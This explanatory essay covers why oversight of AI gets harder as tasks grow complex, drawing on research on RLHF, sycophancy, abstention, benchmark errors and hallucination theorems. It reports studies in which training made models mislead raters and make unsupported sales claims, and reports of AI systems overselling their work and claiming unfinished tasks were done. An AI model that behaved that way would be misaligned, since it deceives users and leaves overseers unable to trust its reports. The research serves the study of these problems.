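# Why AI alignment may get harder as systems grow more capable: checking complex work, plausible wrong answers and abstention

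## What are oversight, plausible wrong answers and abstention?

AI alignment is the field of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of its practice relies on oversight, in which an overseer judges what a system has produced or done and uses that judgement to train the system, correct it or approve its work. The overseer may be a person, a person with help from AI, or another AI system. Oversight depends on the overseer being able to tell good work from bad. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, explains that people can give feedback only as long as they can still evaluate the output, and that even experts may struggle to do so on complex enough tasks.

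A plausible wrong answer is an incorrect answer that a reasonable overseer could take for correct. If the overseer accepts it, it becomes an undetected error, and if that acceptance feeds back into training, the system learns to produce more such answers. A system can avoid these errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. Whether it abstains depends a good deal on how its developers trained it.

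### How a language model learns to answer

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, it processes an enormous amount of writing. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to grade the predictions, and nobody checks whether the sentences are true. The model learns true statements because people write many of them, and it learns popular mistakes for the same reason. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

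A model at this stage can continue text, but that doesn't necessarily make it helpful. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make it more so. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which has three steps. First, people rate a collection of the model's answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to take a question and an answer and predict the rating as a number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without any person needing to read them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well.

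Developers use the substitute because checking the real goal takes too long. Dario Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In their example, developers would like to reward an office-cleaning robot for how happy a user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example. The developers instead reward it based on something quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can earn that reward by hiding the mess under the rug.

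The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says that oversight is difficult both because inspection is costly and because some behaviour is too complex to evaluate well. More money would buy more inspection, but it would not obviously help with the second problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes that problem as a fundamental limit, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Using a cheaper AI system as the judge addresses the cost, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

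The ratings limit what RLHF can achieve, because the reward model is trained on what people approved, not on what is true. Random rating errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but when raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns their shared bias as if it were part of what makes an answer good. Wen and colleagues list several such biases from earlier research: raters under time pressure overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Extra training against the same reward model cannot correct these biases, because it makes the language model better at whatever the ratings measured.

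### Correct, approved, rewarded

Suppose someone asks a model for a short program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The model writes one that sorts the list and returns the middle element. This works for lists of odd length, but the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle numbers, and the program returns only one of them. The person tries it on two short lists, both of odd length, sees the right results and accepts the program. A reward model, trained on human preferences to favor tidy code that runs, scores it 0.9 out of 1.

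A program can be wrong even when a person approves of it and it receives a high reward in training. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three quantities: oracle reward (whether the answer is correct), human reward (whether a person judges it correct) and proxy human reward (the score it gets in training). Determining the oracle reward typically requires experts with no time limit, so it is rarely used as the training signal.

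A model can score highly for output that people dislike, or people can approve output that is wrong. The second problem is more dangerous because checking may not reveal it. One summarising system, trained on a simple automatic score, learned to write high-scoring summaries that were barely readable, and anybody who looked at them could reject them. With the median program, the person has looked and is satisfied. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that an overseer accepts as correct. The main experiment by Wen and colleagues tests whether RLHF raises this rate.

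### Where wrong answers come from

An online shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that a phone supports 5G. The assistant may have lacked the information, with nothing about this phone in its training text or the product sheet. It may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a list of the phone's radio bands. Or its training may have rewarded satisfied customers, and "yes" satisfies more customers than "the sheet doesn't list that". The last possibility is deliberate deception, in which the system represents the phone as lacking 5G but claims the opposite because the customer's false belief serves one of the system's goals.

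The customer reads the same sentence whether the model lacked a fact or had learned to please, so an overseer can't tell from the answer alone which remedy is needed. Better information helps when the model lacks a fact, but it doesn't change a training signal that favours "yes". When both causes are present, the model will tend to fill the gap in its knowledge with something welcome. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and that five deployed assistants showed sycophancy, a systematic tendency to go along with the user.

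The most familiar kind of plausible wrong answer is the hallucination, a falsehood that a language model states with confidence, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Hallucinations arise from the statistics of pretraining and don't require any intent to mislead. Plausible wrong answers also include the median program, which states no falsehood in words.

### What "without intent to deceive" claims

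An error is unintended if a goal of planting a false belief played no part in causing it. Training based on text prediction, ratings and scores is enough to explain such an error. The error need not be random, since training can favour falsehoods that please people, and the system may even carry information that contradicts its own answer. The lack of intent does not clear the developer, who may have known what the ratings would reward.

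Evans and colleagues think intention is the wrong test for an AI lie, because it is unclear what beliefs or intentions most present systems could be said to have. They instead define an AI "lie" as a false statement that a process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. The shop assistant with the bad incentive lies by that definition, whether or not it intends anything.

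For a standard that outsiders could enforce, they propose something easier to assess, the negligent falsehood. This is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The assessment considers what information the system had, what AI of its day could understand about the topic, and how strict the field's standards are, but not why the system made the statement. The assistant's "yes" is negligent if the product sheet said "no 5G", but not if every available source wrongly said "yes". A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than that.

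Why not just require that systems never contradict their own beliefs? Evans and colleagues distinguish two properties:

- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, S is true.

If training rewards both honesty and a certain falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. A truthfulness standard rules this out, but it requires somebody to judge what is true, or at least what is too likely to be false. The standard therefore depends on oversight and weakens where oversight weakens. Evans and colleagues anticipate this problem and compare the overseer of a very capable system to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

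### The argument over "bullshit"

Another approach also considers the speaker's attitude, but describes it as indifference to truth rather than an intent to lie. In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and occasionally fails, whereas ChatGPT only ever produces a likely continuation of a text, even when its answer is correct. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, so its output is at least "soft" bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if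 it has some, its design directs them at sounding human. They argue more tentatively that its output is also "hard" bullshit, which requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims.

One objection comes from Frankfurt's own text, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." By this wording, bullshit involves an aim to deceive, and a text predictor may have no aims. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that some of Frankfurt's own examples lack this aim, so the wider, soft sense of the word, which doesn't require it, is legitimate. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, whatever their accuracy, yields "bullshit without bullshitter".

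That version at least makes indifference a property of training, and so something that could vary from one system to the next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure it. For a set of statements they record *p*, the probability that the model internally assigns to a statement being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

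BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and the sign of *r* then separates sincerity (near +1) from systematic lying (near −1). An index near 1 means that claims have come loose from beliefs. An honest mistake, in which the model asserts something false that it also rates as probable, counts towards a low index.

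Liang and colleagues also ran the shop example as an experiment, in 3,600 simulated scenarios. The assistant's information showed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in a third of the scenarios, showed that it lacked the feature in another third, and was missing in the rest. For Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction raised the rate of false "yes" claims from 11.8% to 67.9% where the feature was absent. Where the information was missing, the rate of unsupported "yes" claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The association between the assistant's information and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the problem was less confusion about the truth than a lack of commitment to reporting it.

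This counts somewhat against Hicks, Humphries and Slater. Before the extra training, the model's claims followed the facts fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models are inherently indifferent to the truth. Indifference looks more like a matter of degree, which training can change. How much training changes it in general is less clear, because the experiment used small models and a reward that encouraged flattery almost as directly as possible. It also measured the model's beliefs by the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer, which is a rough proxy.

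### Declining to answer

The same experiment also measured abstention. When the information was missing, the correct reply was that the feature was unknown. Llama-3-8b gave that reply in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and in 9.7% afterwards.

Ordinary accuracy scores hide such a change because they give zero points for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. Three-way scoring sorts answers into correct, wrong and abstaining. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 40. The first model has the higher accuracy, 60% to 55%, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the second scores higher, 50 to 20. Müller and colleagues report Kalai and co-workers' argument that accuracy-style scoring rewards guessing, since a guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention never does. Evans and colleagues note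 that a system that makes no statements is trivially honest and truthful, so any sensible score has to reward useful answers too.

A system needs some measure of its own reliability to abstain at the right moments. The standard measure is calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that is right half the time and attaches 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. According to the research that Müller and colleagues review, larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But that finding concerns the models' internal probabilities, which users do not automatically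 see.

Vagueness resembles abstention, but an abstention makes it plain that the answer is missing. "Studies suggest our product may help in some cases" makes almost no definite claim, yet it still encourages the reader to buy. Liang and colleagues class such wording as weasel words, a form of bullshit.

Abstention also differs from refusing a harmful request. A model that abstains on the date of an obscure battle would answer if it had the information, whereas a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may have the information and withhold it because of what someone could do with it. More information would remove the reason for abstaining but not the reason for refusing. In practice, both can produce the response "I can't help with that", and an evaluator who counts them together may conclude that a model abstains when it is unsure, when it has only learned to avoid certain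 topics.

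## Why does checking an answer get harder as the task gets more complex?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, sketched the problem as two curves in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly flat, because progress in AI doesn't by itself make people better judges. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the curves cross, because beyond it people's ratings no longer track which answers are good.

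The picture puts both curves on one scale of difficulty, but a task can be hard to do and easy to judge. As Leike himself pointed out in the talk, very few people can play chess like a grandmaster, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make work hard for an overseer to check, so we still need to explain which features of complex work do.

### What gets in the overseer's way

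Length is the most obvious obstacle. An overseer can reject a piece of work after finding one serious fault, but has to check all of it before approving it. Leike gives the example of a language model that writes a program's entire code base. People already miss many bugs in each other's code, and a large code base has many places for subtle ones. Reading time grows at least in proportion to length, and checking time can grow faster when parts of the program affect each other. Ten functions make 45 pairs that could interact badly, while 100 functions make 4,950. Nobody checks 4,950 pairs, so reviewers check a sample or judge the code by whether it looks like careful work.

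An overseer may also lack the knowledge or equipment to see a fault. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike uses nutritional supplements as an everyday example. They frequently lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that the label promises, but finding out takes expensive lab equipment. Buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, and poor products often flood the market.

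In specialised work, a non-expert may not know which test to ask for. Leike gives the example of code for training an AI model. Someone who controls only the source of randomness during training can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick has no reason to check the randomness. The same reviewer would also miss an honest mistake in a place they didn't know mattered.

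People often judge work they don't understand by waiting to see what happens. They don't need to understand an engine to notice that it won't start. This stops working when the results take years to arrive, when too many other causes affect them, or when testing the work is dangerous. Leike gives the example of economic policy, and doubts that there is a good system for working out which policies are good.

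Even experts depend on repeated testing to correct their mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves were supposed to travel through, without supporting evidence. They abandoned it only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues add that testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, and that correction may come too late in AI alignment, where a mistake could surface only after somebody has deployed a dangerous system.

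### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

An answer can be hard to check even when the overseer has the time, the expertise and the results, because experts may disagree on what counts as a good answer. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

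People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. They recognise pictures of buses almost without fail, even though it is difficult to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a separate term, hard-to-supervise, for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding in 1880 whether the evidence supported the aether. Extra reviewers, like extra raters in RLHF, can cancel out unrelated mistakes but not systematic mistakes they all share.

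Peer review gives some idea of how often experts agree when judging fuzzy work. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, committees reached the same decision on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike finds this impressive because he estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. It is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, and Leike leaves open whether the accepted papers advance scientific knowledge.

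Two reviewers of the same paper rarely raise the same criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, puts the overlap between two human reviewers at 3.4%. With so little overlap, there are probably many more faults that neither reviewer found, although reviewers also differ in what they think is worth mentioning. The study found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, which also suggests that the human reviewers left out a good deal.

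Models' abilities are also hardest to measure on fuzzy tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *benchmarking real work*, argues that benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, favour tasks that are easy to grade. These are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on, so the scores overstate what models can do elsewhere. The post describes its supporting evidence, that models seem to do worse under manual grading, as anecdotal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which also draws on its author's experience, reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

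Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they had focused their scalable oversight research on them for a good part of 2025. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers. He also thought that people could still read and understand what models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work the same way once people couldn't.

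### More work than reviewers can read

A reviewer who could judge every piece of work may still not have time to read it all, because AI speeds up writing while careful reading takes about as long as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they are added. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

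The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments.

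He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to submit bug fixes in the following two weeks. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written code without scrutiny. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, it drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

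But reverts and bug fixes reflect only the errors that somebody later noticed. The study is good evidence that human review got thinner at this company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but it doesn't show whether more errors got past review.

A similar imbalance threatens academic publishing. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers have long treated polished prose as a sign of clear thinking and months of effort, which did little harm while writing well was hard. Now one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos doesn't measure this, but the argument fits how reviewers behave when they have too much to read. They rely on quick signs of quality, and good prose is the sign that a language model can most easily supply. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

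### Fewer errors, but harder ones to catch

Even with these obstacles, more capable models may not leave more errors undetected, because they also tend to make fewer errors on the same tasks.

| | Wrong answers | Caught | Undetected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Model B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80% |

The reviewer catches four in five of A's errors and only one in five of B's, but the same number gets through. In general, let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *f* the false positive rate. The share of all answers that are undetected errors is then

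*u* = *e* × *f*.

Moving from A to B raises *u* only if

*f*<sub>B</sub> / *f*<sub>A</sub> > *e*<sub>A</sub> / *e*<sub>B</sub>.

The number of undetected errors rises only if the share of errors that the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here both change by a factor of four, so A and B leave the same number of undetected errors. If the reviewer had caught only one of B's errors, nine would have got through, more than from A, even though B is the more accurate model. If B had made only seven errors, it would have left fewer than A even with no checking, since *f* cannot exceed 1. Finding out which of these happens as models improve requires measuring both the error rate and the share of errors missed.

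Whether A or B is safer also depends on which quantity people care about. If the reviewer accepts every correct answer, 8 of A's 68 accepted answers are wrong (about 12%), compared with 8 of B's 98 (about 8%). An accepted answer picked at random is therefore more likely to be correct if it comes from B, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of B's errors.

B's false positive rate can be higher even if its errors are no more convincing and the reviewer is just as careful. Suppose A's 40 errors consisted of 32 obvious ones and 8 subtle ones. If a developer removes 30 of the obvious errors, the resulting model, B, makes 2 obvious errors and the same 8 subtle ones. The false positive rate rises only because most of the errors that were easy to catch are gone. A rising false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of harm when it is reported without the error rate. With the same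 tasks and the same reviewer, undetected errors become more common only if the model starts making new errors that the reviewer misses. Training that rewards whatever people approve could have this effect.

But the tasks rarely stay the same. Once a model can reliably write single functions, its users ask it for whole programs. The error rate can then rise again, while the reviewer has more code to check and less idea what to look for. Leike's curves matter most in this situation, because people can use the gains in accuracy to take on more ambitious work.

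The number of undetected errors also depends on the number of answers, *N*, and equals *N* × *e* × *f*. If the company that He and colleagues studied had kept the same rates while its output grew 3.1-fold, it would have had 3.1 times as many undetected errors. For the number to stay level, *e* × *f* would have had to fall by about two thirds.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike himself makes the best-known case against his pessimistic picture. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argues that evaluating work is easier than generating it in many domains. Computer science has a precise version of this idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are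 much easier to check than to solve. Similarly, a simple program can check each step of a formal proof that took a mathematician years to find.

In ordinary life, too, judging work is often easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would be essentially random if this didn't work at all. If most of what people want from AI is also easier to judge than to do, they could supervise systems that are much better than they are at the work itself.

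The objection is right for many tasks, especially when an answer comes with its own evidence or a quick, safe trial can settle the matter. Suppose someone asks whether a route through 50 cities can be shorter than 3,000 kilometres. If a system answers "yes", it can supply the route, and anyone can add up the distances. If it answers "no", nobody knows of any comparably short evidence it could supply, because the claim covers every possible route.

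Software has the same asymmetry. One input that makes a program fail proves it has a bug, but a program that has passed a thousand tests may fail the next one. In his talk, Leike stresses that a bug is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed to the line and supplied the input, but admits that this may not uncover all the problems in the code. Because bugs are easy to confirm, it is attractive to have AI critics search for them and people check what they find, but approving the whole program still depends on the search having missed nothing important.

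The principle is also only about relative difficulty, so checking can be easier than producing and still be too much work. Reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes about 1% of the effort of writing it, by Leike's figures. At that rate, if a system did 100 years' worth of human research in a week, reviewing it would take about a year of human work.

Leike also lists exceptions, where producing something is easier than checking it. It is easier to write a signature than to tell whether one is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some encrypted data contains one. Work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work.

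He also leaves open whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it for fear of what it might do. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He refers to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Particular programs can still be easy to analyse, so the theorem doesn't rule out careful review. But the example shows how much easier checking is when the reviewer can try things out. A reviewer who can't run the code has to judge it by reading, much as people have to judge an economic policy before they can see its effects.

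Even when tests and proofs are available, they can settle a narrower question than the one people care about. The faulty median program, for example, passed a valid test on two lists of odd length. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement captures what people meant, and that judgement can be fuzzy.

### Errors in the answer keys

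Even clear-cut checks, such as answer keys and automatic tests, can be wrong, because the people who build a benchmark have to write them and make mistakes when the problems are hard. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses tests to decide whether a model has solved a real programming problem. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The sample wasn't random, but the problems with flawed tests alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

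FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is, whereas an undetected error makes it look better. A wrong entry in an answer key can cause both problems, since it rejects the right answer and accepts the same mistake from a model. If developers train a model on faulty tests or keys, they also reward it for matching the faults.

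Errors in a benchmark's answer key are easy to overlook while models are weak. Suppose 5 of 100 answers in the key are wrong. When a model fails 70 problems, those 5 hardly affect its score, and nobody has much reason to suspect them. When a later model fails only 8, they may account for most of its failures. Somebody then has to work out whether the model or the key is wrong, on problems that few people can solve.

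## Why do language models give confident wrong answers without intending to deceive?

A language model can make convincing mistakes even if every sentence in its training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace these mistakes to the statistics of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nature published a version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, the title Georgia Tech had used when announcing it.

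In their main example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each invented a different one. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", while the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". A reader who knows the field but not the dissertation couldn't tell which was real.

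These answers sound confident because the model's uncertainty is in its probabilities, which the reader doesn't see, and doesn't show in the sentence. Suppose a model is completing "Kalai's birthday is" and gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability. It still has to produce one of them, and the result looks like the sentences it learned from, in which people state birthdays without hedging.

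### The "is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues compare generating answers with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that generates only valid answers must, in effect, be able to tell them from errors. A model that can't tell them apart will therefore generate some wrong answers.

To make this exact, they define a test in which a classifier labels question-and-answer pairs as valid or as errors. Each question has a set of plausible answers, some valid and some wrong. In half of the pairs, the answer comes from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. In the other half, the answer is picked uniformly at random from all the plausible wrong answers to that question.

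Nobody needs to build a separate classifier, because the language model can serve as one. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, so one can set a threshold and label an answer valid if its probability is above it. Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − *k*/*K* − δ.

- err is the share of the model's answers that are errors, when it picks its answers at random according to its own probabilities.
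- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong when it serves as the classifier.
- *k* is the largest number of valid answers that any question has.
- *K* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has. The threshold is 1/*K*.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own answers have a probability above the threshold and how often the answers in the training text do.

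A birthday that the model has never seen illustrates the theorem. There are 364 wrong dates, so *K* is 364, and *k* is 1 if we leave out "I don't know". The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Its only mistake is on the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 1/2. None of the model's answers or those in the text exceed the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

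### Why a failed test implies wrong answers

The proof divides the classifier's mistakes into wrong answers above the threshold and valid answers below it.

A wrong answer is above the threshold if the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/*K* when someone asks the question. The test pairs the question with that answer with a probability of at most 1/(2*K*), because wrong answers make up half of the test and there are at least *K* to pick from. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

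The proof uses calibration to handle valid answers below the threshold. The answers in the training text are all valid and make up half of the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of the training text that lies below the threshold. A well-calibrated model gives low-probability answers about as often as the text contains them, to within δ. Each question has at most *k* valid answers, and each of those below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/*K*, so together they can make up at most *k*/*K* of the model's output. The rest of its low-probability output must be wrong. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

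The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose 70% of the answers in the training text lie above the threshold but only 60% of the model's own answers do. Slightly raising all the probabilities above the threshold, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the model's loss (the measure of its error in predicting the text). Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which this adjustment changes the loss, so δ must be zero once training reaches a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

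This is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, because it compares the model with the text at only one threshold. There is some evidence that pretrained models meet the stronger condition too. In OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

A model can avoid errors by departing from the statistics of its training text, but pretraining discourages this. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements. If that phrase never appears as an answer in the training text, the model puts all its probability on an answer that has zero probability in the text, so the gap between them, δ, is 1. A model that only recites sentences from its training text also makes no errors, but it predicts new text badly.

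### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not establish when a model will fail the "is it valid?" test. Kalai and colleagues work out one case in full, that of arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules. Sums are systematic, so a model can learn to add numbers it has never seen together.

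The theorem on arbitrary facts uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once divided by *N*, the number of training examples. If 100 statements mention 20 people once each and 5 people 16 times each, the singleton rate is 20% (20 of 100 statements), even though 80% of the people (20 of 25) appear only once.

Counting singletons is based on a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 butterfly sightings, and 200 of them are of species seen only once. The method estimates that about 20% of future sightings will be of species the naturalist hasn't recorded. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, people will probably ask about many others that never appear there.

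The errors the theorem describes come from these missing facts. Even if the model has memorised every birthday that appeared once, it has no information about the others. The proof therefore treats the missing birthdays as if they were assigned at random after training, so nothing in training could have helped the model find them.

In the theorem's setting, a calibrated model answers a given kind of question or says "I don't know" in the same proportions as the text it learned from. People rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday, so a model that imitates their writing will rarely say that it doesn't know.

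Theorem 2 holds for any training method and states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The 2 appears because each question now has two valid answers, the correct one and "I don't know". The term with *N* is a safety margin for chance variation in the training data. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per birthday and δ equal to 0, the bound depends on the size of the training set as follows:

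| Training examples | 2/*K* | Sample-size term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.903 | −70.8% |

With 100 million examples, the model must get at least about 18% of its answers wrong. No method could prove a much higher minimum, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%. At this singleton rate, the bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, for sets with fewer than about 330,000 examples, such as one with 10,000. The theorem's safety margin is too wide at those sizes to rule out any error rate, so a negative bound doesn't mean that models trained on small sets make fewer errors.

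*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of the result, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of its bounds becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. This might suggest that developers could avoid hallucinations by collecting more text, but Kalai and Vempala removed the dependence on training set size by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities of the facts are. *Innovation* also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the conclusion that its hallucination rate roughly equals the share of missing facts.

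More text lowers the singleton rate if it mostly repeats facts already there, but the rate can stay the same if the text keeps introducing people who appear only once. This fits Kalai and colleagues' observation that large models seldom err on Einstein's birthday, which many texts mention, but invent dates for people whose birthdays may appear only in an obituary.

### Invented references and miscounted letters

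Missing facts don't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles tend to appear more than once in the training text, so their analysis gives no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. The analysis also gives no statistical reason for mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn.

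These errors must have another cause, and a likely one is that the model represents the subject poorly. It may have learned what a reference on a given topic looks like, with plausible authors, title and journal, without learning precisely enough which references exist. The singleton theorem could still apply to obscure works that appear in only one bibliography.

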